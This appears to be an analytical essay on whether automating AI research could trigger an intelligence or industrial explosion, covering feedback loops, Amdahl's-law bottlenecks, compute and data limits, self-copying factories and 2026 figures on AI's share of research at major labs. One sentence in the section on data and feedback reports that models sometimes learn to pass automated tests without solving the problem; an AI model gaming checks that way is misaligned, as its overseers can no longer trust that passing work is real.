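In Burtsev's basic model, the overall level of effort does not affect whether the reproduction number is above 1. A company that doubles its spending makes faster progress but also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and the two effects cancel out. Rapid progress is therefore not evidence of self-amplification. A loop can also pass the threshold without visibly accelerating at first, especially if each development cycle is long. However much effort a company adds, the effect of an improvement cannot grow by more than the reproduction number in each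 cycle, so the generation time still limits the speed.

Self-amplification can also end. As researchers exhaust one approach to AI, further gains get harder and the number falls back below 1, unless somebody finds a new approach.

Measurements at a single company may miss self-amplification across several companies. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads to further improvements worth 0.7 as much at the same company. Suppose it also leads to improvements worth 0.4 as much at the rival, through published research, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Neither company would be self-amplifying on its own, but together they would have a reproduction number of 1.1 (0.7 plus 0.4).

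Burtsev's distinction affects how to interpret the strongest recent evidence of acceleration. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as of October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR estimated the true speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times and attributed about 80% of it to AI. This evidence is newer than Naam's September estimate and weakens his argument that AI progress had shown no sign of accelerating.

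The evidence has gaps. Anthropic redacted much of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. *Iron Makes Iron*, a commentary by an OpenAI employee, notes sceptics' objection that the company's spending on computing power was growing faster than its models' capabilities. But even if METR is right, a doubled pace does not show that the reproduction number is above 1. Machines that join a research team speed it up, and the pace can then level off or decline, as in the second worked case. In a self-amplifying loop, later generations of models would keep adding to the pace even if the company stopped adding researchers and chips.

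## Tasks, computing power and waiting times that hold progress back

A growing automated workforce may not always be able to put its extra labour to use, although most estimates of the returns to research effort assume that it can. A bottleneck is an input or task that limits the speed of the whole process however fast the rest becomes. Possible bottlenecks in AI research include work that only people can do, computing power for experiments, data to learn from, and steps that take a fixed time.

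### The last human tasks

Suppose people do a share h of the work at their usual speed, and machines do the rest s times as fast. If the steps follow one another, a project that used to take a year now takes h + (1 − h)/s years. The whole process therefore speeds up by a factor of:

1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program can run on many processors. In an example from a Taylor & Francis textbook, 99% of a program can run in parallel, but the program runs only 50 times faster on 100 processors.

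| Share of the work left to people | Speed-up if machines are 1,000 times as fast | Speed-up if machines are a million times as fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 1% | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 999 |
| None | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Even a small share of work left to people limits how fast research can go. If people still do 10% of the work, research can become at most about ten times as fast, however fast the machines are. The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic is about the limit if people still do half the work.

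Research can also speed up suddenly when machines take over the last of the human work. If machines are 1,000 times as fast as people, research becomes 11 times faster when they take over the final 1%. If they are a million times as fast, it becomes 10,000 times faster. While people still do that 1%, improvements to the machines hardly affect the pace of research, so anyone who judged the machines by that pace would badly underestimate them.

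The jump happens only if machines take over the last human tasks quickly and no new ones replace them. If machines take them over one by one across ten years, the same gain arrives gradually. Research may also keep producing harder tasks. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model an economy in which machines take over ever more complex tasks. If there are enough very complex tasks, people never run out of work. Some human work also always remains in Tadepalli's model of AI research, where each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of what is left. After five doublings, about 1% would remain, and further doublings would shrink that share without eliminating it.

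A company might also choose to keep people in the process to check quality. Suppose reviewers examine one result in twenty, and each review takes a fifth as long as a person would have needed to produce the result. People then still do 1% of the original work, which limits the speed-up to 91 times instead of 1,000. The reviews may be well worth having, but a rival that dropped them would work 11 times as fast.

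The formula is a strict case, because it assumes that nothing can substitute for the missing human work. In practice, machines that cannot tell which of a hundred ideas is the best might simply test all hundred. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). In Tadepalli's model, research with unlimited machine labour can speed up by at most:

1 ÷ h^(1/(1 − σ))

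If σ is 0, no task can stand in for another and the speed-up can't exceed 1/h, as in Amdahl's law. If σ is 0.5, a human share of 10% allows a speed-up of up to 100 times. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the same share allows up to about 370 times. But that value comes from a model of the whole economy, and Tadepalli considers anything from 0 to 0.83 possible. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks, which nobody has measured well for AI research.

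### Automating software and hardware research together

Tasks that resist automation may matter less if machines also improve the chips they run on. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which discoveries in one field make research in other fields more productive. For example, better chips can run more automated researchers, who can then improve both software and chips. Higher output also pays for more research, which raises output further. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

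*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language account of the basic model, calculates that growth would become explosive if machines took over just 13% of tasks in every sector. Taking over 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of goods and services, because returns have diminished much less in chip research than in other fields.

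These figures are so low partly because the basic model has no bottlenecks. A 1% increase in machine labour always raises output by the same percentage, however much machine labour there already is, so a shortage of human work never slows growth. Davidson and colleagues do not think the real economy works this way. Once they allow for bottlenecks, extra machine labour raises output less and less as long as people keep the same tasks. Growth can still become explosive, but only if machines take over new tasks fast enough.

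Tadepalli's model has a similar condition. Chan and colleagues see Davidson and colleagues' result as indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would hold back progress.

As a result, forecasts differ enormously. In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, which leaves out bottlenecks, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. A model by the economists Charles Jones and Chris Tonetti includes bottlenecks and, according to a summary from Princeton (2026), suggests that AI may deliver explosive growth, but with a 75-year delay caused by the tasks that improve slowly.

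History gives some support to the slower forecast. As The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* explains, services that are hard to make more efficient have absorbed a growing share of people's income, and according to US data, this uneven progress has slowed overall productivity growth. But past machines usually automated one kind of task at a time. If a single AI system can learn many kinds of tasks at once, the share of work left to humans could shrink much faster than it ever has.

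Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* describes a model in which rapid automation, for instance over less than ten years, causes a short surge in growth even though some work still requires people. The surge could be abrupt, but its size is uncertain because nobody knows how much more productive machines would be at the tasks they took over.

Including hardware makes acceleration more likely but probably less abrupt. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself, and the loop through chip technology about 65%. But the chip loop is slower because it has to wait for factories and energy.

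### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If the automated workforce grew a hundredfold on a fixed stock of chips, each researcher would have at most a hundredth as much computing power for experiments as before. Tadepalli's model leaves out this problem, so its results do not show whether experiments would become a bottleneck.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, investigated whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. A larger workforce could design experiments more carefully, choose them better or learn more from small ones. Whether this is enough depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power:

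- If it is above 1, labour can replace computing power easily enough that an explosion requires only returns to research effort above 1.
- If it is exactly 1, an explosion requires the returns multiplied by labour's weight in research to be above 1. With returns of 1.6, labour's weight would have to be more than 62.5%.
- If it is below 1, the shortage of computing power eventually caps research effort. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, in which case a constant human staff could have produced one without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

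They estimated the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee, which suggests that the two are good substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, meaning that when pay rose by 1% relative to the price of computing power, computing power per employee rose by about 2.6%.

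Whitfill and Wu got the opposite result from the same history when they measured experiments by their size relative to the company's largest models. They then estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that thinking cannot replace experiments at all.

The two versions give different results because they imply different prices. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training runs become a thousand times bigger. An experiment at a hundredth of the size of the largest run then costs a hundred times as much as before. In the first version, companies bought more computing power as it got cheaper, whereas in the second they spent more and more on experiments even as each one got more expensive, which suggests they could not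 do without them.

Both estimates are weak. They use only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also lacked figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, the ratio that The Information, a news outlet, reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the second version most, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The first version relies on raw computing power, but if that were the right measure, adjusting for the size of training runs should have made no difference, and it reversed the result.

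The underlying question is whether researchers must test an idea at a large scale before they can trust it in a large model. Chan and colleagues note that researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in the largest systems, but can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a single improvement in extrapolation would not remove the bottleneck. If a test at a thousandth of full size became good enough, a company could run a thousand times as many tests, but the automated workforce would eventually outgrow those too, so machines would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. More efficient training would not solve the problem either, because the company would also use it to build a more powerful model, which would need more demanding tests.

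### Data and feedback

AI systems also need something to learn from. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028. Human experts can demonstrate tasks, but they may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for systems that already outperform them.

In mathematics and programming, developers have found a way around this shortage. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a computer checks them, and training reinforces whatever led to the successes. A proof checker can verify every step of a proof, and automatic tests can show whether a program gives the right outputs. Models sometimes learn to pass such tests without solving the problem, but the feedback is fast and cheap, so a company can give a model more practice by using more computing power.

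Biology offers less feedback of this kind because living bodies respond slowly to drugs and differ from one another. Management may be harder still. Someone who reorganizes a company might wait a year for the results, could not rerun that year with the old structure, and might disagree with colleagues about whether the change had worked. By comparison, an agent that can test a piece of code in ten minutes gets about a thousand rounds of feedback in a week.

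Much of AI research resembles programming, since agents can change a system, run it and measure whether it improved. Other parts, such as choosing a research direction that will pay off only after a year, are more like management and give few chances to practise. An idea that works in a small model may also fail in a large one. Machines could therefore automate the routine parts of AI research, where results can be checked quickly, while people still make the strategic decisions. Under Amdahl's law, the time taken by those few decisions could then limit how much the research as a whole speeds up.

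Data may not be a hard limit. Cunningham and colleagues mention an argument that most algorithmic progress has in effect allowed models to learn more from the available data. If that continues, a fixed supply of data could support much better models. But using existing data better would not supply knowledge that nobody has recorded, such as how a new drug affects patients.

### Training runs

Some steps take time however many researchers are available. Chan and colleagues think the most significant is probably the training run, which can take three months or more. Amdahl's law applies to these waits as well as to human work. If a company takes a year to develop each new model and three months of that is training, doing everything else instantly would make the cycle only four times as fast.

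Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in their article for Forethought that more efficient algorithms could keep shortening training runs. However, a company has to divide each efficiency gain between shorter runs and better models. If efficiency doubles, it can train an equally good model in half the time or a better model in the same time. It could also cut a three-month run to about 2.1 months and still give the new model the benefit of 1.4 times as much computing power.

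If the company did this every time, its training runs would last 3 months, then 2.1, 1.5, 1.1 and so on, and even infinitely many would take only about ten months in total. Retraining would therefore slow the acceleration but not necessarily stop it, as long as researchers could double efficiency in each shorter round and the runs had not yet reached a minimum length.

Companies can also avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much this approach can improve a model. If the largest gains require a new model, companies would still have to wait for a full training run for each generation.

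### How many researchers can work at once

Even with plenty of automated researchers, progress could be limited by how far their work can be divided. Adding a second research team, unlike adding a second identical factory, doesn't double output if both teams discover the same algorithm. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) points out that standard models allow for some duplication but still assume that enough researchers could achieve any rate of progress, which he considers implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

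Two things limit how much AI research can happen in parallel. First, many calculations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but do not finish each one sooner. Second, researchers have to coordinate. A million of them are useful only if they pursue different ideas, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. They could not try every possible model at once, because even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models.

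Trammell calls the tools that raise these limits "parallelization technology". An accurate simulator of a production line is one example, because it lets engineers test many changes at the same time. Another is Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents. Research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them together. Once machines do the research, there are three possibilities:

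| How fast parallelization technology improves | What happens to progress |
| --- | --- |
| At least as fast as the research workforce grows | It accelerates as in the standard models |
| More slowly than the workforce grows, but faster than technology in general | It still accelerates, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth | It may become faster, but does not keep accelerating |

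In Trammell's model, returns to research effort above 1 are therefore necessary for an explosion but not sufficient. Past data may not reveal the extra condition. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so the difficulty of coordinating millions of them would hardly show up there.

Machines may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything the existing ones know, without years of education, and they can share code and experimental records. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks developers should eventually be able to make teams of AI systems more varied than teams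 of people.

Progress could also come from better researchers instead of more of them. AI systems might quickly develop better judgement about which ideas to pursue, which would speed up research without adding more researchers to coordinate. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he argues that the usual evidence cannot establish this by itself and is especially unreliable for predicting when it would happen.

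Naam found that adding AI agents to hard problems brought only weak gains, which is consistent with a limit on parallel work. But those gains reflect current coordination methods, and the important question is how fast those methods will improve. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Researchers could find the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate one another's work, then test how far better coordination tools move it. If that point stayed at, say, 10,000 agents, a company able to run 20 million would gain little from running more than 10,000.

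## Growth from machines that build machines

Even a company with many automated researchers depends on people to build the plants that supply its chips, laboratories and electricity. Machines that could build these plants, and more machines to run them, would end that dependence. This could lead to an industrial explosion, in which physical growth is rapid because machines can build, run and repair the factories that make more machines.

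### A machine that copies itself

In the late 1940s, von Neumann worked out how a machine could, in principle, build a copy of itself. The obvious design seems to need a blueprint that includes the blueprint, which must include another, and so on forever. He avoided this by having the machine use one set of instructions in two ways. It first follows the instructions to build a new body, then copies them without interpreting them and puts the copy into that body. Biologists later found that living cells use DNA in the same two ways.

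One version of von Neumann's machine floated in a store of ready-made parts, which left out most of what engineers find difficult. To close the production loop, machines would have to dig and refine ore, generate electricity, make parts such as motors and chips, assemble and repair machines, and build the factories. No single robot or factory would have to do everything. The industrial economy as a whole already reproduces itself, but it relies on people at almost every stage, and machines would have to take over their work.

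Growth can take off even while people still do some of the work of building machines. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, supposes that people must keep doing one task in twenty. Workers displaced from the other nineteen could move to that one, so production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran short of labour.

Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, thinks that control has held robots back more than hardware has. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through them, so machines under competent control can already do skilled physical work. He argues that an AI able to do every job a person can do at a computer could supply that control. This is convincing for tasks that people already do remotely, but less so for jobs such as maintaining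 a chip plant, which nobody has yet done entirely through robots. It also leaves open Lee's worry that robot bodies are less durable than human ones.

### From an intelligence explosion to an industrial one

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how automated research could lead to automated industry. In this scenario, AI matches human researchers and keeps improving. The added research effort then causes a "technology explosion", a large and lasting rise in the pace of technological progress in general. The resulting technologies would include cheap, dextrous robots, which would start the industrial explosion.

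They estimate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold, allowing for duplicated work and ideas getting harder to find. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, or less than 1.5-fold in a decade. Even their conservative forecast has AI research effort growing ten-million-fold once AI has matched people. They think a 10,000-fold increase would be enough, even though slow experiments and scarce equipment would waste some of the effort.

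The forecast depends on how much the researchers added later contribute. In a note, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a formula in which research gains rise only with the logarithm of effort. Under this formula, a ten-million-fold increase in effort makes progress about 13 times as fast, even before ideas get harder to find, and they concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear. The formula matters because Naam found logarithmic gains in the clearest evidence on teams of AI agents.

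MacAskill and Moorhouse's case for fast industrial growth starts from the profits. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 to buy and $25,000 a year to run. If it works around the clock in place of people who earn $50,000 a year for a 40-hour week, it does about five people's work and pays for itself in less than six months. Reinvesting the proceeds could therefore double the number of robots in that time. The return would shrink as robots multiplied and pushed down the price of their work, so the calculation applies best to the early years. They also give a slower example, in which automated factories take two years to build an equal number of new ones. If three-quarters of them do this and the rest make other goods, the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years.

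Industrial growth would in turn speed up AI. Forethought, the research group MacAskill and Moorhouse belong to, distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms on existing chips. In the chip-technology loop, it designs better chips, though existing plants may need new equipment to make them. In the chip-production loop, it builds more chip plants, along with the mines and power stations that supply them. Each loop is slower than the one before it, but the two chip loops can continue after software improvements run out. Only the chip-production loop needs an industrial explosion.

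### Why replacing labour changes growth

Economists often describe production with a formula such as:

Output = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

L is labour, K is the stock of machines and buildings, and A is the level of technology. If the number of workers is fixed, doubling the machines raises output by only 23%, because there are not enough people to operate them. A thousand times as many machines would produce eight times as much. If machines also supply the labour, L and K can double together, and output doubles too.

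The difference is very large once the economy reinvests part of its output in more machines. In every row of the table, the number of machines initially grows at a rate that would double it in a year if it continued. All rows assume that technology never improves and machines never wear out.

| Rise in output from 1% more machines | Time until there are 1,000 times as many machines |
| --- | --- |
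| 0.3% (people supply the labour) | 257 years |
| 0.7% | 33 years |
| 0.9% | 14 years |
| 1% (machines supply the labour) | 10 years |
| 1.1% | 7 years |

Growing from one million to one billion robots takes about ten doublings. This would take ten years at one doubling a year, or ten months at one doubling a month. Both paths are exponential. Growth would become singular only if the doubling times kept shrinking towards zero.

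Construction time prevents this. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, part of a technical series by Binder, the growth rate g of a simple self-copying economy satisfies:

g × e^(g × delay) = a

Here a is the machine stock's yearly output as a multiple of its own value, and the delay is the time before new machines start work. Suppose machines produce their own value every month. Without a delay, they would double about every three weeks. With a six-month delay, they double every 2.9 months. Making them ten times as productive shortens this only to 1.4 months. More productive machines therefore help less and less unless they also shorten the delay.

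### Is explosive growth hard to avoid?

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as world output growing by at least 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate. The paper finds that standard economic models tend to predict such growth once AI can replace people in most or all tasks.

Their simplest model assumes no technological progress. It depends mainly on the cost of the chips and power needed to do an average worker's job. They put this at about $15,000, based on estimates of how much computation the human brain performs. At that price, an economy that reinvested 20% of its output would grow explosively. If the brain does ten times as much computation, the cost is $150,000 and the economy would have to reinvest all its output to do the same. The calculation leaves out robot bodies, but it also uses 2023 hardware prices, which were halving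 about every two and a half years.

Growth can be faster still if the larger economy also funds more research. Using Bloom and colleagues' figures on how fast ideas get harder to find, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth becomes hyperbolic if 1% more machines and automated workers raise output by more than about 0.68%, because research contributes the remaining 0.32%. They still give only about even odds that widespread automation will lead to explosive growth this century, since the models must be applied far beyond the conditions in which they have been tested.

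In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond disputes the models. He expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but doubts that growth could stay at 30% a year. One of his objections is that the models are too sensitive to how much output additional machines produce. If 1% more machines yield even slightly less than 1% more output, growth eventually fades, and if they yield slightly more, output accelerates toward infinity.

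This is a good reason to distrust predictions of infinite output, but a much weaker reason to rule out an abrupt change. In the table above, when the return falls from 1% to 0.9%, the thousandfold increase takes 14 years instead of 10. The delay is long enough to rule out an abrupt change only when the return is much lower.

Hammond also expects that, without a major breakthrough, the 0.32 credited to research will drift towards zero. Growth would then no longer be hyperbolic, but it could remain exponential as long as doubling every input doubled output. That condition fails when something important cannot double, such as land, a mineral or the number of customers.

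Another objection is that demand limits growth. A pizzeria that keeps getting more efficient will eventually feed everyone who wants pizza, and its discoveries do not help anyone make hamburgers. Hammond argues that whole economies face the same limit, because people have limited time to consume things. Owners who spent all their income on more machines would end up with machines that sit unused, like China's empty apartment towers.

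Binder replies by counting physical output instead of its money value, which would fall as goods became plentiful. He estimates that giving everyone in the world the material living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Ordinary demand could therefore absorb at least three doublings, if people had the income to buy the goods. Beyond that, growth would depend on owners who wanted industrial capacity for its own sake, most obviously states competing for military power.

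The economists Trammell and Korinek reach a related conclusion from a review of growth models. In a wide range of models, automating production so that machines can copy themselves dramatically raises growth, whereas automating research speeds up this shift but may not cause it alone. Most writing on the singularity has nearly the opposite emphasis, treating research as the main driver.

### How fast industry could copy itself

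Binder has tried to measure the speed of this growth using US government tables that show what each industry buys from every other. An aluminium smelter, for instance, buys ore, electricity and machinery, and the makers of that machinery buy aluminium. Von Neumann had shown how to calculate the fastest rate at which such a network can expand if it reinvests everything it makes. Binder replaced human labour in the 2017 tables with the cost of robots and chips, and found that the network could double roughly every year.

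The rapid growth would come mostly from reinvestment. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and much of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Extra factories would be of little use today because nobody would be free to staff them. If robots could staff them, an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

The result holds under several changes in assumptions. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, making both robots and their computing power ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time only to just over two years, even if factories run no harder than they do now. Factories designed for machines could double faster. Part 3 leaves out offices and other things that only human staff need, and allows older methods that used more labour and less equipment, since labour would be cheap. With these changes, the doubling time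 falls to between four and eight months.

These are maximum speeds for an economy already devoted to heavy industry and machine-building. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and services and too few machine tools to grow that fast, so Binder calculates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. His estimate assumes that AI can already do the work and that no new technology follows. Such an expansion would transform the world, but it would not by itself compress years of technological progress into months. People would see construction begin several years before growth reached full speed.

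### Delays that slow the climb

Robot-making starts from a very small base. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. They expect production to be limited most by precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Factories make about three million of one type each year, and each humanoid needs six, so current output is enough for at most 500,000 robots a year.

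Manufacturers can make more gears for robots, but new plants take six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. In the Second World War, the United States needed four years to create a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with huge government spending. Denain and Rivière consider a scenario in which robots become useful enough at the end of 2027 that demand is practically unlimited. They think factories could then clearly be producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Their forecast leaves out the contribution of robots to building more robots, which would matter more once there were millions of them.

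Chip plants may be harder to multiply than gear factories. In the discussion below Part 1, one reader suggests that doubling the production of advanced chips every year could be the main obstacle to doubling everything else. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that investors can allow for long construction times by starting more plants earlier. But an input that makes up a small share of the cost can still be hard to replace. An economy with plenty of steel but too few chips cannot make robot controllers from the extra steel. The tables also group many products together, and Binder accepts that one of the larger categories could hide a shortage.

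Another reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* thinks memory chips give a good indication of what such a squeeze looks like. AI companies can immediately outbid other buyers for existing chips, but they cannot buy chips from plants that have not been built. Data centres also depend on other facilities that are slow to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a power station or high-tech factory usually takes one to three years.

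Energy would also slow growth for a while. Binder estimates that building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. An economy that switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would take closer to two years than one to double.

Better technology could shorten that considerably. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* notes that a power system cannot multiply faster than it generates the energy used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, it needs ten days to generate that energy. Binder designs a solar grid from thin panels that need to last only a year, and finds that it could double in ten days to a month. The design requires cheap robot labour and some materials that nobody yet produces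 at scale. He also thinks that robots and chips, with their longer supply chains, might limit growth more than energy would.

### Limits that cap the level

Thorstad argues from the slowing of Moore's law that self-improving machines will run into physical limits. Engineers have fitted more transistors onto each chip by making them smaller, and the smallest are now only about ten times as wide as an atom. Quantum effects interfere with transistors at that scale, the extra power they need threatens to overheat the chip, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

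Atomic size limits how much computing a flat chip of a given area can do, but not how many chips the world can make. An economy that doubled its number of chip plants every two years would double its computing power every two years even if the chips never improved. Thorstad's argument therefore counts heavily against the chip-technology loop and much less against the production loop, where the cost of the plants matters more. He is right that it takes time to produce materials and build plants and power stations.

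Computing also has a minimum energy. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives the formula, which the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. Erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, that is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. According to the figures in Part 1, a current AI server uses enough energy on each operation to erase about 140 million bits at that minimum. Even if every operation had to erase a thousand bits, chips could in theory become about 100,000 times as efficient, or about 17 more doublings, though engineers may never get close to that.

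Raw materials limit growth, but the limit depends on price. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that enough solar power to multiply the world's energy use by 100 would need about 20 billion tonnes of copper, if solar power kept using copper at today's rate. Known and suspected deposits hold about 6.6 billion tonnes. Ordinary rock holds far more, but it is only about 0.006% copper, so extracting one tonne would mean processing roughly 17,000 tonnes of rock. Long before that, builders would probably switch to aluminium, which makes motors and transformers somewhat bulkier. A copper shortage would therefore make growth more expensive without setting a firm limit.

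Sunlight and heat set firmer limits on growth. People use energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the sunlight falling on 2% of the oceans could supply 100 times as much energy as people use now, though solar panels would need several times that area because they waste most of the light and stop working at night.

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. If it came from nuclear power or fossil fuels, the waste heat alone would warm the planet by about one degree Celsius after a hundredfold increase in energy use, and by roughly ten after a thousandfold increase. Solar panels add much less heat, because most of the light they absorb would have warmed the ground or the sea anyway. Growth on Earth cannot continue past such limits, whatever the machines invent. But a hundredfold increase takes between six and seven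 doublings, so if energy use doubled every year, industry could grow for more than six years before waste heat warmed the planet by one degree.

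## How far AI research ran without people by late 2026

AI systems already do much of the work of AI research, although robots still build very few robots. In 2026, AI companies began publishing figures on how much of this research work their systems do. The figures range from over 80% to zero, depending on what each company counted.

### Code, tasks and who leads the work

The highest figure is for code. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

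The share of code written by Claude measures only who typed it, so a program that Claude wrote from a one-line request counts the same as one that a researcher dictated function by function. Anthropic itself warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, according to The State of AI, a news site. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that reviewing the code had become the constraint, because people still did it. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the steps that aren't sped up limit the overall gain.

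So much extra code probably means some extra research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put the eightfold increase in code into several standard economic models. Every model implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Kwa assumes that a line of the new code is as useful as a line of the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Favaro and Wright published in September 2026, asks who leads the work instead. They used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no person is involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic applied the scale to internal records such as Slack messages.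 Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the results: Claude led 26% of the research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. (Chan and colleagues put the starting figure at 1%, in March.)

None of the work was at AL5. Naam saw no autonomously completed research in Anthropic's chart because he was counting only AL5, while others cite the 26% at AL4. Chan and colleagues add to the confusion by describing that 26% as work completed autonomously under high-level supervision, when Anthropic's definition of AL4 requires only that the AI do most of the task.

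Significant autonomy, in which nobody directs or corrects the steps, lies somewhere between AL4 and AL5. AL4 work falls short of it whenever the supervisor has to correct the AI. AL5 requires more than significant autonomy, because the AI must also find the problem and put the solution into use by itself. Some of the 26% may therefore have been significantly autonomous, but the index does not show how much.

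OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them between January and July, and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Naam reads its charts as showing that the agents finished 86% of tasks of under 15 minutes without help. They needed more help on longer tasks. People stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

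OpenAI also measured how much its researchers used agents. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labour, and the median researcher was using over $600 worth of computing a day at public prices. These figures measure input, so an agent's hours count equally whether or not it makes progress.

OpenAI concluded that it had built the automated "research intern" it had promised for September, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. The company hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. Chan and colleagues note that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 failed some debugging problems from the company's research that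 experienced staff can solve in hours or days.

Google has been vaguer. In a statement that METR published in May 2026, quoted by Chan and colleagues, Google said that AI played some part in almost all its coding, technical design and research ideation, "to different degrees depending on the task". This describes how widely Google's staff use AI, but not how much the AI can do without them.

### Why the time horizons are so much longer

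METR's time horizon measures how long a task an AI system can complete, based on how long the task takes a person. METR hired programmers and timed them to set the task lengths, and it usually reports the length at which a system succeeds half the time. One task, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, is to speed up a tool for simulating financial trades by rewriting parts of it for graphics chips, which takes a person about eight hours. GPT-2 could manage tasks of about two seconds and GPT-5 tasks of about three hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

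Naam compares such numbers with OpenAI's records, and estimates from those records that agents reached 80% success only on research tasks of about 15 minutes. Part of the difference comes from the required success rate. At 80%, METR's time horizon for Mythos Preview drops from at least 16 hours to about three.

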